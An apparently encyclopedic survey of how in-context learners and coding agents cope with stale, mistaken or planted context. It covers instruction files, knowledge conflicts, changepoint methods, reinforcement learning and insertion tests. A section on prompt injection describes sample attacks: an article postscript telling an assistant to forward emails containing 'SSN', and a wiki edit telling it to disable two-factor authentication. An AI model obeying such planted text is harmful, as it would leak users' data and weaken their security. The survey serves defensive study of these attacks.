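# Robustness of in-context learners to outdated or misleading context

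## In-context learners and the ways their context can be wrong

An in-context learner is a model whose weights stay fixed after training and which adapts to a task only through its context, meaning everything it receives as input when it answers or acts. The context can include worked examples, records of past rewards, retrieved documents, stored notes and the results of tool calls. Large language models in everyday use adapt this way, as do some agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). These models can take up new tasks without retraining, but wrong information in the context can change what they do just as correct information can. Research on their robustness examines how they behave when part of the context is outdated, mistaken or planted.

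An ordinary software upgrade can make a model's context wrong without anyone intending to mislead it. The developers of Supabase, a database platform, moved their dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces. Their repository also held a file of notes for coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. The notes had been correct before the upgrade, but Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found that for 13 days afterward the file still listed the version as React 18 and included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns. An agent that started work during those 13 days had notes that contradicted the code.

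### Learning without changing the weights

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the behaviour of such a learner as π_θ(a | o, C), the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a given its current observation o and context C. For a chatbot, the observation might be a question and the action its answer. θ stays fixed while the model is in use, so the model can adapt only through C.

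In the more familiar kind of learning, training changes the model's weights θ. A training procedure computes a loss L that measures how badly the model did on some experience τ, then replaces θ with θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; τ), where α sets the size of the step. The updated model acts differently from then on without seeing τ again, whereas an in-context learner needs the evidence in its context every time.

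Deleting a false line from the context removes its influence on the next answer, unless the model has already copied the falsehood into its own notes, whereas deleting a false example after training does not undo its effect on the weights. But false context is also easier to introduce, because it takes only the ability to put text where the model will receive it, while altering the weights takes access to the training process.

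To test whether a model is learning from its context, Run and Ding propose a counterfactual check that pairs the same observation with two different contexts and looks at whether the behaviour changes in the direction each context supports. A model that gives the same answer whatever examples precede the question has learned nothing from them, however long its prompt is. It is giving its prior, the answer or action that training alone would produce. Run and Ding study in-context reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts repeatedly and the evidence includes its past actions and rewards, but the term "in-context learner" also covers a language model that answers one question from one document.

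### What fills a context, and who writes it

A typical context contains text from several parties. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, assigns every message a role. In the October 2025 edition, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, tool messages from programs, and assistant messages from the model. These roles don't reliably show who wrote a message. The user role is also a catch-all for data that someone wants to supply. Developers may also submit assistant messages that the model never produced, so a model's record of its own earlier turns can include text someone else wrote.

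Retrieval-augmented generation is one of two mechanisms that bring in most of the outside material. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context before the model answers. This is the usual remedy when a model's training data is out of date. However, the search commonly ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so an old edition of a manual can rank about as high as the current one.

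The rest of the context comes from the agent loop. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model requests a tool call, such as a web search or a command that runs tests. The software carries out the request and appends the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer context. This repeats until the model ends its turn. A wrong result at the third step is therefore still in the context at the tenth, along with whatever the model concluded from it.

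Long tasks overflow the context, so agents also write for their own later use. They summarise the conversation and restart from the summary, or keep notes in a file outside the context and load them later. In some systems, a lead agent hands parts of the task to sub-agents. Anthropic describes how each sub-agent may explore at length and return a summary of one or two thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The lead agent then has the sub-agent's conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

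| Part of the context | Who can write to it | A common way for it to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Project maintainers; sometimes an agent that drafts the file | The code changes and nobody edits the file |
| Worked examples | Developers and users | A wrong label, or an example from a different task |
| Past actions and rewards | The environment, through the agent's log | The rule behind the rewards changes |
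| Retrieved documents | Anyone whose text the search covers | Old editions, errors, pages written to deceive |
| Tool results | The program, and whoever controls its data | Faults, old stored values, tampering |
| Memories | The model, drawing on earlier sessions | The user moves house or changes their mind |
| Other agents' notes | Other models | An error arrives without its source |

The context of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can mix evidence of different ages. Claude Code loads the project's instruction file at the start of a session and opens other files as it needs them. The instruction file describes the project as it was when the file was last edited, while the code is current when the agent opens it. The difference between the description and the code can grow large if an agent drafted the instruction file and nobody revised it afterwards, which *Configuration Smells in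 AGENTS.md Files* (2026) calls "init fossilization".

### Four kinds of bad evidence

One line in the instruction file of pyflow, a tool for analysing programs, can illustrate all the distinctions. It gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for running one group of tests, which worked until the developers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds` in July 2026. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old line remained after two later edits of the file.

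Obsolete evidence was true when somebody recorded it but has since been superseded. It is hard to detect from the context alone because it is specific, well formed, and consistent with other documents of the same age. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which a combat specification still referred to data fields that the developers had replaced. An agent working from the specification routed the damage calculations through the abandoned code. The output looked correct, and only testing revealed the fault.

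Suppose instead that a maintainer had mistyped the folder's name on the first day. The line would then be honestly mistaken, because its author meant it to describe the project but it never did. If an outsider had slipped in the name of a folder of tests that always pass, so that faulty code would look sound, the line would be adversarially planted evidence. "Misleading evidence" covers both cases, since each supports a wrong answer and neither was ever true of the task. The wording could be identical in both, and the model has no direct access to anyone's intentions. In practice, the cases differ because an attacker can choose the claim, its phrasing, its position and the number of copies for their effect, whereas nobody selects honest errors this way.

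Irrelevant evidence is true but does not bear on the task, such as a correct line about how to build the documentation when the task is to run the tests. Checking facts will not catch it, because it is accurate. It does harm if the model treats it as a clue or if it takes up space that useful evidence needed.

### Evidence against the prior, and evidence against evidence

Bad evidence does its damage in competition with something else, and the competitor may sit in the weights or in the same context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses a taxonomy of knowledge conflicts from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, which separates the two. A context-memory conflict sets the context against what the model absorbed in training. An inter-context conflict sets pieces of the context against one another. (The survey also has a category for models that answer differently when a question is rephrased, which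 needs no bad evidence at all.)

When context conflicts with a model's prior, either one can be out of date. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `scipy.histogram`, which the SciPy library's maintainers removed in favour of `numpy.histogram`. A model trained before the change learned the old name, so its prior is wrong and a notice of the change in the prompt is right. The context is wrong if a model trained after the change is given an old tutorial that recommends `scipy.histogram`. In both cases, the model sees text that contradicts its training.

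*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) contrasts work aimed at making language models rely exclusively on the context they receive with work that treats the context as a possible source of error. Neither approach works as a general policy, because a model fails on the old tutorial if it always defers to its context, and on the notice of removal if it always trusts its training.

A single contradiction also doesn't show which side is out of date. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that has learned over thousands of games that a certain key opens a certain chest. If the key fails once, it may just have jammed, but three failures in a row suggest that the lock has changed. Similarly, when a coding agent's familiar function call fails, the cause may be a typo, an unreliable test or a new version of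 the library.

When two pieces of context disagree, the model's prior may not help. A model may have seen both versions of React many times in training, but its training data could not show which one Supabase was using in a given week in 2026. It has to judge which source is newer, which is the thing itself and which describes it, and whether two documents that agree are independent or one copies the other. Sometimes these clues don't settle the conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) concerns agents whose memory contradicts their library of stored procedures when the two have equal standing. A single file can also contradict itself. Anthropic's documentation, which *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* cites, warns that if two rules conflict, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily".

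### Context validity

Obsolete evidence can become correct again. If the Supabase developers had found a serious fault in the new dashboard and gone back to React 18, the old notes would have been right again, and an agent that had thrown them away would have had to relearn them. The same is true of any setting in which conditions recur, such as a market with seasons or a machine with two modes.

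Run and Ding capture this with the notion of context validity. An item is valid at a given time if using it leaves the learner's decisions at least as good, in the environment as it then stands, as ignoring it would. They express the value of an item c in a context C as

ν(c) = E[ Q(s, a | C) − Q(s, a | C without c) ],

where Q is the reward the agent can expect from situation s onward after action a, and E averages over the situations and actions that may arise. A positive ν means that the item helps, a negative one that it harms, and a value near zero that it makes no difference. The React 18 notes would have had a positive value before the upgrade and a negative one after it, without a word of them changing. The upgrade is a regime change, a point after which the rule that generated the earlier evidence no longer holds.

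On this definition, the usual shortcuts for choosing evidence (age, resemblance to the present situation, and past success) are all fallible. An old record may suit the present regime, while one made a minute before the rules changed may not. Resemblance is misleading when the scene looks the same but the reward has moved, and an expert's successful demonstration is bad guidance once the buttons do different things.

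The definition measures an item's effect on a particular learner, not whether the item is true. A false sentence that the model ignores scores zero, and a true sentence that it misinterprets can score below zero. The definition also values items one at a time. If two files contain the same outdated line, removing either copy may change nothing, in which case each scores about zero even though the pair does damage. An agent in the middle of a task cannot compute ν, because it would need to know the environment it is trying to infer. Experimenters who know the right answer can estimate something close to ν by adding a chosen piece of bad evidence to a context and comparing the model's behaviour with and without it.

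### False evidence and planted instructions

Prompt injection is a related problem that is easily confused with this one. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model receives as data. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary. A postscript to the article asks the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to a stranger. The postscript's author has no right to give the assistant orders, even if the postscript contains no false statements.

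The standard defence ranks sources by their authority to give instructions. OpenAI trains its models to give priority to the system, then the developer, then the user, then tools, and instructions found in a tool's output carry no authority by default. This ranking is of little use against false evidence. If a weather service returns yesterday's temperature, the output contains no instruction to ignore, and the agent consulted the service in order to rely on its answer. An agent that disbelieved everything from low-ranking sources would avoid being misled by them, but it couldn't learn anything from them either. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI's August 2026 update to this guidance clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which is closer to the problem of evidence.

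Instruction files can contain descriptions worded as commands. "Use print() for progress messages", for example, describes how the code looked when somebody wrote that line. Xu and Wu contrast it with "Run the tests before you commit", which is a real rule and cannot become false in the same way. Claude Code passes the whole file to the model as instructions, while the code itself arrives as the output of a tool. Xu and Wu argue that training against prompt injection therefore gives the outdated description priority over the code that contradicts it. They infer this from how the software delivers the two texts and did not examine the models' internal workings. If they are right, a defence against planted instructions makes one kind of obsolete evidence harder to correct.

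The two problems also occur together when a user delegates authority. In another of OpenAI's examples, an employee asks the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page, which an attacker has altered by adding an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. Because the user told the assistant to follow the page, the ranking of instruction sources does not settle whether it should comply. The assistant has to judge from the evidence whether a real IT department would write such an instruction.

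## How much weight old evidence should get when the world may have changed

A learner can cling to old evidence by giving it too much weight, or forget it too readily by giving it too little. Criticizing a model for either mistake requires some way to work out the right weight. In simple statistical problems, one can calculate it.

Suppose a context lists 100 measurements of some quantity in the order they were taken, and the learner has to estimate the current value. The first 80 scatter around 0 and the last 20 around 1, with a noise variance of 1 throughout. The average of all 100 has an expected value of 0.2, far from the current value of 1. The average of the last ten has the right expected value, but its variance is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the full average, because it uses a tenth of the data. These estimates can be compared by their mean squared error, which is the squared bias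 plus the variance.

| Estimate | Expected value | Variance | Error after the change | Error if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Average of the last 30 | 0.67 | 0.033 | 0.14 | 0.033 |
| Average of the last 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of the last 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average with a discount of 0.9 per step | 0.88 | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.053 |

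(The discounted average multiplies the weight of every earlier measurement by 0.9 each time a new one arrives.)

The last column shows how much ignoring older measurements would increase the error if all 100 had come from the same source. A learner that used only the last ten would have had ten times the error of one that used them all. Averaging the last 20 works best after the change, but choosing that number requires knowing when the change happened.

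The size of the change matters too. If the value had moved only from 0 to 0.3, the full average would have had an error of 0.068, still better than the 0.1 of the last ten. For any shift smaller than 0.375, a learner choosing between those two does better to keep the 80 obsolete measurements, even if it knows that they are obsolete. (An agent that earns rewards has a further cost to consider, since it may have to spend actions on finding out whether anything has changed.)

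### Forgetting only when the data call for it

A learner that doesn't know when the change happened can still choose a sensible window of recent observations to learn from. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) divides the error from using the latest r observations into a statistical error, which comes from having too few observations, and a drift error, which comes from older observations no longer matching the present. The learner cannot observe the drift error directly, so the method in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) starts with a window of one observation and lengthens it while a condition on the data holds. The condition compares the error bounds of different windows and doesn't require an estimate of the drift.

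This kind of caution does little harm when the data are stable. The 2023 algorithm doesn't need to be told in advance whether the data are drifting, and if they are not, its error guarantee worsens only by a factor of about log T inside a logarithm, where T is the number of observations. The tenfold loss in the table comes from using a fixed short memory, which discards old observations whether or not the data are drifting.

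The Bayesian approach weighs all possible windows instead of picking one. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) computes a probability for every possible "run length", the time since the last change. At each step, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero, and the prediction is an average over all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities (as restated in *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection*, 2021). Old evidence therefore loses influence gradually, as the probability that it still applies falls.

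How quickly this happens depends on how common the learner thinks changes are. In the example above, a learner might know that the value is either 0 or 1 and start with odds of 99 to 1 against a change. Each measurement taken after the change adds 0.5, on average, to the log odds that a change has happened, so the learner needs about nine of them to reach even odds. A learner that starts with odds of 9 to 1 against needs only four or five. Both reason correctly from the same measurements. An observer who saw only the slower one might call it stubborn, but that would be fair only if changes are more common than it assumed.

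### A lock that may have changed

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues turned the example of the failing key into a text game where the prior, the evidence and the best action are all known exactly. An obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside it. In the normal world, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces the word "nothing" in both worlds.

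Let ν be the share of chests whose lock has changed. A run of k failures with the key is certain in a changed world and has probability 0.2^k in a normal one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed after k failures is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) 0.2^k).

For ν = 0.05, the probability of a change rises from 5% before any attempt to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Each failure is five times as likely in a changed world as in a normal one, so the odds of a change go from 1:19 to 5:19, then 25:19, then 125:19. If 30% of locks change, one failure raises the probability to 68%.

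The agent should switch to the hammer before it is 50% sure that the lock has changed. With one attempt left, the hammer works if the lock has changed, which has probability π. The key works if the lock has not changed and the key does not fail, which has probability 0.8(1 − π). The hammer is the better bet once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. This threshold is below one half because the key is unreliable even if the lock has not changed. With ν = 0.05, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

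A player that chose each tool with the probability it assigned to that tool working would do worse. After two failures it would choose the hammer 57% of the time and the key 43% of the time, and would win about 47% of its last attempts. Always choosing the hammer at that point wins 57%. A model in this position can therefore be judged by how closely its probabilities match the posterior or by how often it chooses the better bet, and it can improve on one standard while getting worse on the other.

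### What reinforcement learning does to the weighing

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues controlled the prior by generating the entire training corpus with a scripted player, which produced 9 million games. The player tried the usual tool first and, after k failures, switched to the other tool with probability π(k). They then trained small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on these games and measured how each model divided its probability between the two tools at a given point in a game.

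The trained models hedged almost exactly as the scripted player did. For a rule that changed 5% of the time, they gave the hammer a 22% probability after one failure and 56% after two, compared with 21% and 57% for the posterior. They also distinguished reliable rules from unreliable ones. When a rule had appeared in only 900 games, their predictions changed less with each failure, although one might expect a model to drop a rule more easily if it had seen little of it.

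The models then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward for leaving the room in time. This changes the weights, so it affects how the finished model treats the evidence in its context. The training moved the models' choices towards the better option in both directions, although it could plausibly have made them too likely to keep trying the key, which works in most games and so brings most of the rewards. After one failure of a reliable rule, when trying the key again is the better option, the hammer's share of choices fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, it rose from 56% to 77%. For a rule that changed 30% of the time, it rose from 67% to 84% after a single failure. On problems held out of the training, reinforcement learning closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy. The models' probabilities no longer matched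 the posterior, which the reward did not require.

This worked only because the original models already switched fairly often. In a second set of corpora, most games came from a player that kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter in the reward-based training. When the corpus contained a switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, models learned to switch in nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, they learned to switch in none of 90 runs. In those runs, training cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

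Near the boundary, most runs learned to switch either on all nine test rules (53 of 210 runs) or on none (138), and only 19 learned to switch on some. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the rules share one mechanism, something like "if the usual tool fails, try the other", though they did not look inside the models to check.

A run's chance of success could be predicted before training from the way the algorithm learns. The algorithm has the model make a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt with the group's average. If every attempt fails, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that group. The model can learn to switch only from groups in which at least one attempt switches and succeeds. The expected number of these groups in a run can be calculated from the original model's probabilities. The chance of success was 10% with about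 10 expected groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

The count explains why, with the total number of attempts fixed at 102,400, groups of 4 succeeded in nine runs of ten and groups of 256 in only one. Groups of 256 leave room for just 400 problems, and if 5% of locks change, the hammer can win on only about 20 of them. That allows about 20 successful groups, fewer than the 35 needed, however many attempts each problem gets. Showing each of the 400 problems eight times created new groups, and all ten runs then succeeded. The count also correctly indicated that some of the "impossible" cases needed more training. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

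The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate, for example, raised the requirement two- or threefold. The models were tiny, the language had 108 words, and the study covered one family of algorithms and one kind of conflict, in which the agent's own attempts fail. One hypothesis for larger models is that they may keep to an outdated action after reward-based training because they almost never tried the alternative during that training.

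### Transformers that learn to detect a change

The key-and-lock models chose between two known possibilities, but in many tasks the learner must also work out what the new rule is. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in linear regression. Each example pairs an input x with a label y, which is a weighted sum of the components of x plus noise. The weights change from w₁ to w₂ at an unknown point in the sequence. The learner is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, whose attention layers let each position use information from earlier positions.

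The ideal prediction averages over every place where the change could have happened:

ŷ_t = Σ_k α_k(t) m_k(t).

Here m_k(t) is the prediction for example t from a regression fitted only to the data after position k, and α_k(t) is the probability, given everything seen so far, that the change happened at k. If the rules before and after the change are very different, the probabilities soon concentrate on the true position, and the earlier data lose their influence.

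Dudley and colleagues prove by construction that a transformer can approximate this average arbitrarily closely. The first layer computes running totals of the products that a regression needs. The second looks up the total at each candidate position and subtracts it from the current total, leaving the sum over only the later examples. The remaining layers use these sums to fit a regression for each candidate, score how well each candidate explains the data, and combine the predictions. The lookup needs one attention head (a unit that retrieves information from chosen positions) per candidate. A single head is therefore enough if the exact position is known, but the model may need as many heads as there are earlier positions if nothing is known about the timing.

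The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Dudley and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 30 examples, with the change at a random position from 10 to 20, and tested them on 5,000 sequences with the change at position 12. Some models received no information about the position of the change. Others received that interval, the exact position in advance, or the exact position once the change had happened.

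At the change, the models without advance notice made errors almost ten times as large as they had made with no data, because they were confidently applying the old rule. The models given the position of the change in advance only returned to their starting error, because they had information that the old rule had ended but no examples of the new one yet. A model given this information one step late caught up immediately. Models that had to detect the change from the data needed several more examples, but so did the ideal average, which their error followed closely. An error just after a change therefore doesn't prove that the learner is faulty, because the best available method makes it too.

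Discounting old evidence also reduced accuracy before the change. The models that weren't given the change's position were already allowing for it, so they predicted less accurately than the models that were given it.

In one variant, the new weights were almost exactly the negative of the old ones. The old data were still useful there, since a learner could reverse the sign of what it had learned from them. The trained transformer did about as well as an ideal method that uses this relationship. Adams and MacKay's method would not have used the old data this way, because it assumes that the rules before and after a change are unrelated.

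Similar results held when each sequence was the path of a moving system whose dynamics changed partway through. Dudley and colleagues also gave an existing forecasting model the date of a change without retraining it. On records of infectious disease in Thailand, an input giving each observation's position relative to a policy change cut the error by about 25% for forecasts that started shortly before the change. The benefit faded afterwards as new observations arrived. Knowing the date of a change can therefore replace some of the evidence a model would otherwise have to wait for.

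### A learned preference for recent evidence

Weighing every possible change point is laborious. A simpler design lets all evidence fade at a constant rate, like the discounted average in the table, and Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analyse a transformer component that works this way. Linear attention, a cheaper relative of the standard kind, keeps a running summary S of the context and adds a term for each new item. Gated linear attention shrinks the summary before each addition:

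S_i = λ S_{i−1} + v_i k_iᵀ.

The vectors v_i and k_i come from item i, and λ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The contribution of an item that arrived n steps ago is multiplied by λⁿ. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary linear attention, which never discounts an item for its age.

Here the regression rule drifts at every step instead of jumping once, with the new weights equal to γ times the old ones plus a random disturbance. Qin and colleagues show that the error depends on λ and γ together and, by their approximations, is lowest at some λ below 1. In two limiting cases the best λ is close to γ, so forgetting should be faster when the rule loses its relevance faster. Their experimental results were consistent with this. Stacking several layers reduced the error further, possibly because the layers can forget at different speeds.

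They describe the mechanism as a learnable recency bias, but their analysis uses one λ for all items, and the experiments compare different values of λ. The theory does not cover the original design of gated linear attention, in which the model computes a separate gate for each item from the data. In principle, separate gates would let the model forget quickly after a surprise and slowly otherwise.

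Qin and colleagues also replaced the attention in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with linear attention, testing versions with and without a gate. Given labelled examples, the gated version was more accurate at classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the logical relation between sentences. They attribute the improvement to real-world data being non-stationary. But the labelling rule never changed partway through a prompt in these tests, so the improvement is weak evidence about how the gate handles obsolete examples.

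Constant fading also goes wrong when an old rule returns. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) tests this with TabPFN v2, a fixed-weight model that makes predictions for tables of data from labelled rows in its context. A separate policy chooses which rows the model sees. If that policy always drops the oldest rows, it has already discarded the ones it needs when an earlier regime returns. However, clearing the context at each detected change also restored performance, because enough new rows arrived within two batches. Mixing rows from different regimes in a stored context could cancel the benefit of storing them. Keeping old evidence is worthwhile if relearning would be slow and the learner can tell which regime each item belongs to.

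### Why these results do not transfer directly to large language models

The small transformers were trained on data with the same noise, kinds of rule and range of possible change points as their tests. The models of Dudley and colleagues learned without being told that the change point fell between 10 and 20. Every one of their sequences also contained exactly one change, so the experiments cannot show whether the models would have kept relying on old evidence when nothing had changed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues likewise fixed how often their rules changed, and their models learned that rate from millions of games.

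A large language model learns from text in which facts go out of date at very different rates. A capital city may stay the same for centuries, while a software version may last a few weeks. Nobody sets a rate of change for the model to learn, so nobody can calculate a single correct posterior to compare it with. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues faced this problem when they tested OLMo-3-7B, an openly available language model, on their game. After one failure, the model's final version switched tools 95% of the time for rules on which its prior was weak and 74% of the time for rules on which it was strong. On a last attempt, switching after one failure is the better choice only if more than about 14% of locks have changed, so whether the model switched too early depends on a rate that its pre-training did not fix.

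In experiments where researchers control the probabilities, language models tend to forget old evidence at rates that differ by model. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed several models 100 coin flips, with a 0.75 probability of heads for the first 50 and 0.25 for the rest. They compared each model's predictions with a Bayesian calculation that multiplies its counts of earlier heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip (γ plays the role that λ plays in gated attention). A γ of 1 would mean perfect memory. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. At 0.91, a model's memory extends over about 11 flips. At 0.31, the latest flip carries about 69% of the weight, so a single tail can overturn the estimate of a coin that usually lands heads.

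Gupta and colleagues report that instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, generally shortens this memory. In their three pairs of models, γ fell from 0.88 to 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.49 to 0.31 for Gemma, but rose from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested the same three families on two tasks. One was much like the example at the start of this section, with a mean that moved from 2 to −2 halfway through 100 observations, and the other used a die whose favoured face changed. They too found γ below 1 for every model. The two studies disagree about the mechanism. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's attention to earlier flips and the quality of its estimate, whereas Zhang and colleagues report a strong link in one model.

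Discounting old evidence would be reasonable if the models did it only when something had changed. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on coins that stayed the same for 100 flips, so every flip deserved equal weight. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to an even split, while larger models' estimates frequently moved too far towards certainty of heads or tails. Smaller models could also give visibly different estimates for the same flips when these arrived one per turn rather than all in one prompt.

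Stating the facts in words did not reliably help either. Gupta and colleagues told models how often a coin landed heads. Models without instruction tuning mostly ignored the statement and kept giving heads a probability of around 60 to 80%, and instruction-tuned models did only somewhat better. By contrast, the forecasting model of Dudley and colleagues made good use of a date supplied as a number. Gupta and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Samanta and colleagues all used fairly small open models, because their methods require the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. Their results don't show how the largest current systems would do.

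Coin flips also differ from most of the information in a real context. Each flip is a noisy observation that carries the same weight as any other, so a model can detect a change only by counting many flips. A coding agent that finds React 18 in the project notes and React 19 in the file that sets the installed version needs to read that file only once, provided it recognises that the file records the current state.

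## How an insertion test is built and scored

An insertion test compares a model's behaviour with and without a chosen piece of bad evidence, such as the line in the React notes that gives the old version. The experimenters know which evidence is bad because they inserted it, so they can tell whether it caused a wrong answer. They can't tell this if anything else differs between the two runs, such as the length of the prompt or the wording of the instructions.

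Observing an agent at work is easier than running an insertion test, but the results are harder to interpret. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) groups an agent's answers by what its memory system, Mem0, had retrieved. The agent was right 70% of the time when Mem0 retrieved only the factual evidence, 36% when it also retrieved a conflicting memory, and 6% when it retrieved only the conflicting memory. This suggests that conflicting memories do harm, but each group contains different questions, and those for which Mem0 retrieved a conflicting memory may be harder anyway. An insertion test avoids this problem because the agent answers the same question with and without the conflicting memory.

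### A task the model can still solve

A wrong answer shows that a model relied on bad evidence only if the model could have found the right answer. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) test sub-agents that inherit notes from the agent that launched them. In one task, the context lists grocery purchases of $40 and $30 and restaurant bills of $50, $25 and $40, and the model has to name the category with the higher total. An inherited note says that groceries are highest, which was true before the later restaurant bills. All the amounts stay in the context, so the model can add them up and ignore the note.

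The task must also suit the models being tested. Hu and Ramachandran kept only tasks on which every model scored between 40% and 90% without any notes. They dropped a scheduling task because the smallest model scored 19% and the others at least 97%. A model that scores very low has little accuracy to lose, and one that scores very high may not need to consult the notes. In another discarded task, about spending limits, a model with 8 billion parameters chose the decoy answer on all 80 questions before it had seen any note. If it had chosen the decoy again after reading a false note, the note would not have been the cause.

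### Keeping everything else the same

The prompt and the decoding settings, which control how the model chooses words, must be the same in every condition. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports that Reddy and Challaram raised accuracy by 10.8 points on a test of updated facts when they used a fixed rule instead of a language model to pick the newest fact. However, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues point out in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) that this comparison also changed the prompt, the output format and the temperature (how random the model's word choices are). The gain therefore can't be credited to the rule alone.

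Length is harder to hold fixed, because inserting evidence makes the context longer. One solution is equal-size substitution, in which experimenters remove an unrelated statement of about the same length for each bad one they insert. When the test requires many copies of the bad evidence, they can instead compare the copies with the same amount of neutral filler.

Hu and Ramachandran tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with filler and two other controls. Every context in this comparison contained the base evidence (the purchases, in the example) and one correct note, followed by 8, 16 or 32 copies of further text. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with the base evidence alone.

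| Repeated text | 8 copies | 16 copies | 32 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete conclusion | −4 | −6 | −15 |
| Obsolete conclusion, reworded each time | +9 | +1 | −11 |
| Neutral filler of the same length | +35 | +33 | +33 |
| Correct conclusion | +36 | +36 | +36 |

The filler row rules out length as the cause of the harm, and the last row rules out repetition. The gains come from the correct note, which raised this model's accuracy by about 31 points on the full benchmark. The reworded notes test whether the model was merely copying a string it had seen many times. They also lowered accuracy at 32 copies, but this comparison used only 40 scenarios and its 95% confidence interval runs from −24 to +3, so copying could still explain part of the effect.

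Whether a test finds harm can depend on the dose, or amount of bad evidence. On the full benchmark, the same model scored 24 points higher with a correct note and one obsolete copy than with no notes, but 19 points lower with 32 copies, so testing only one dose could have produced either result. Position also matters, since accuracy fell by 15 points with 32 obsolete copies at the end of the context but rose by 14 with the same copies at the start. A test that always puts the bad evidence last therefore partly measures the model's bias toward recent text. Hu and Ramachandran chose the end because they were simulating a sub-agent that receives its parent's latest working notes.

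### Choosing the bad evidence

A contradiction can be explicit or implicit. "The capital of India is New Delhi" explicitly contradicts "The capital of India is Grosseto", and a model can detect this by comparing the two sentences. The contradiction between the note about groceries and the list of purchases is implicit, because the model has to add up the purchases to detect it. A model that accepts the note may have relied on it too much or may be bad at arithmetic, and its accuracy without the note helps distinguish these explanations.

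The bad evidence should also resemble errors that occur in practice. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that look up answers in a collection of Wikipedia pages. In one condition, the search tool returned paragraphs from pages other than the one the agent had requested. An agent confused by misplaced text might still cope with ordinary search errors, so they added a condition with passages that were on topic but wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) likewise varies how plausible the false tool results are, and also how the tool presents them.

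In a task with several steps, experimenters must decide how long the misleading evidence lasts. If every search returns misleading text, the agent can rely only on its prior. If only an early search does, the agent has a chance to correct itself. Zhang, Wan and colleagues ran both versions, because a single test could not show whether an agent was unable to recover or had no opportunity to.

Most insertion tests use a fixed adversary, meaning that the experimenters choose the bad evidence without looking at how the model responds. An optimised adversary tries many versions and keeps the most damaging. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues that uses an automated tree search to find distracting text for a given model. A fixed adversary suits questions about ordinary errors, while an optimised one suits questions about deliberate attacks.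 A good score against a fixed adversary is weak evidence that a model can withstand deliberate attacks, because an attacker needs only one version that works.

### The measures

Let A_clean be the model's accuracy with only faithful evidence, A_bad its accuracy with the bad evidence inserted, and A_none its accuracy with the same prompt but no task evidence. Two measures follow directly:

accuracy drop = A_clean − A_bad

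value inversion = A_none − A_bad.

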